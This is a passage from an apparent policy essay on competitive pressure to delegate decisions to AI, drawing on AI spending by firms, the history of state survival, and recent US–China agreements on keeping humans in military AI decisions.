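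Large firms' spending, however, suggests that they expect to benefit from AI. According to Financial Express, Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.29 billion, against $1.16 billion a year earlier, and more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, each spent at least $100,000 with it over 12 months. These firms could be wrong about the benefit, as the banks were when they copied their rivals' borrowing. The spending is also concentrated, with five customers supplying about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of the year.

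Customers can also switch suppliers to save money. Pinterest told investors that using open models, which a firm can adapt and run itself, had cut the cost of some operations by more than 92 per cent compared with equivalent closed models. A developer that charged more to pay for extra safety work could lose such customers. Rules that applied only to the largest developers would not prevent this if the alternatives were exempt.

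### Why states rarely die out

Selection among states is weak because few states now disappear. Fazal (2007), in *State Death*, found that about half the countries on a map of 1816 have since disappeared, but that such deaths have been rare since 1945. She credits much of the change to an international norm against conquest, which the United States has supported. A government that is slow to adopt AI might lose influence or a war, but its country would probably still exist afterwards. So if delegation spreads among states, it will spread mostly because governments change their policies, as most of the banks did.

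Imitation is one way this happens. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that rival states copy the military methods of the most capable among them. One of his examples is Admiral Tirpitz, who persuaded Germany to build a battleship fleet because he thought the country could challenge Britain at sea only with similar weapons. Fear can have the same effect sooner, because a government may act on what it suspects a rival is building before anyone knows whether it works. Delegation can spread in either way without being an advantage. Governments could all adopt a practice that weakened them all if each believed that its rivals gained from it.

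But a practice that spreads through fear is also easier to reverse than one that spreads because those without it die. A cautious plant that has died cannot return, whereas a government that stops fearing its rivals can change its policy back. Governments can also copy each other's restraint, just as they can copy each other's risk-taking.

The United States has so far refused to slow AI development. At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, President Donald Trump said his country opposed "anything to control or stifle SI", using his preferred name for AI, super intelligence. He also said it had some bad elements that people must manage very carefully, as Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails 'super intelligence' while calls for caution at APEC summit* reports.

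At home, Trump's government has relied on promises. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. An auditor could still help by exposing a company that broke its word, but a company that found the promise too burdensome could abandon it, much as Anthropic dropped its own pledge in February.

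In September, China and the United States agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which agree on these points and differ mainly in what they call the technology. The channel could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it does not limit what either government builds or delegates to AI.

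In November, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, went further and agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is a limit on delegation itself, between the two states with the most reason to fear each other's AI. It could be enough to stop a race driven only by fear.

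The promise is still vague. The account comes from a television interview with the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who also said that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", without settling whether it could be in smaller ones. China's state news agency reported more generally that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) gives both versions and adds that the United States will continue to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China.

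Checking the promise would also be difficult. Suppose an officer has to approve 600 AI-selected targets an hour. A person is involved in every decision, but has only six seconds for each. A rival government could count missiles with satellites, but it could not see how long the officer spent on each target.
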